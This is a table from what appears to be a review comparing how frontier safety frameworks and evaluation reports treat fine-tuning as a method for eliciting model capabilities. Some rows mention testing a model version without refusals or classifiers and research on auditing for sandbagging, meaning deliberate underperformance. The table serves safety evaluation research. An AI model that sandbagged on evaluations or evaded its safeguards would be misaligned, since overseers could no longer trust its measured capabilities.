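| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | April 2026 | Not named as a test method; "other augmentations" could include it | None in the framework |
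| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | July 2026 | No elicitation method in the main sections; modified weights named as a threat | None in the main sections |
| SecureBio | GPT-6.2 Astra testing report | December 2026 | Describes a version without refusals or classifiers | Not established, since a developer can make such a version without fine-tuning |
| AI Security Institute | Early lessons from evaluations | 2024 | Lists training on questions and answers from the tested field | Stated as a method in use |
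| AI Security Institute | Elicitation protocol, public summary | 2025 | Not among the listed examples | None in the summary |
| Taylor and colleagues | Auditing Games for Sandbagging | December 2025 | Recommends that developers train on the tested task | Yes, on models built for research |
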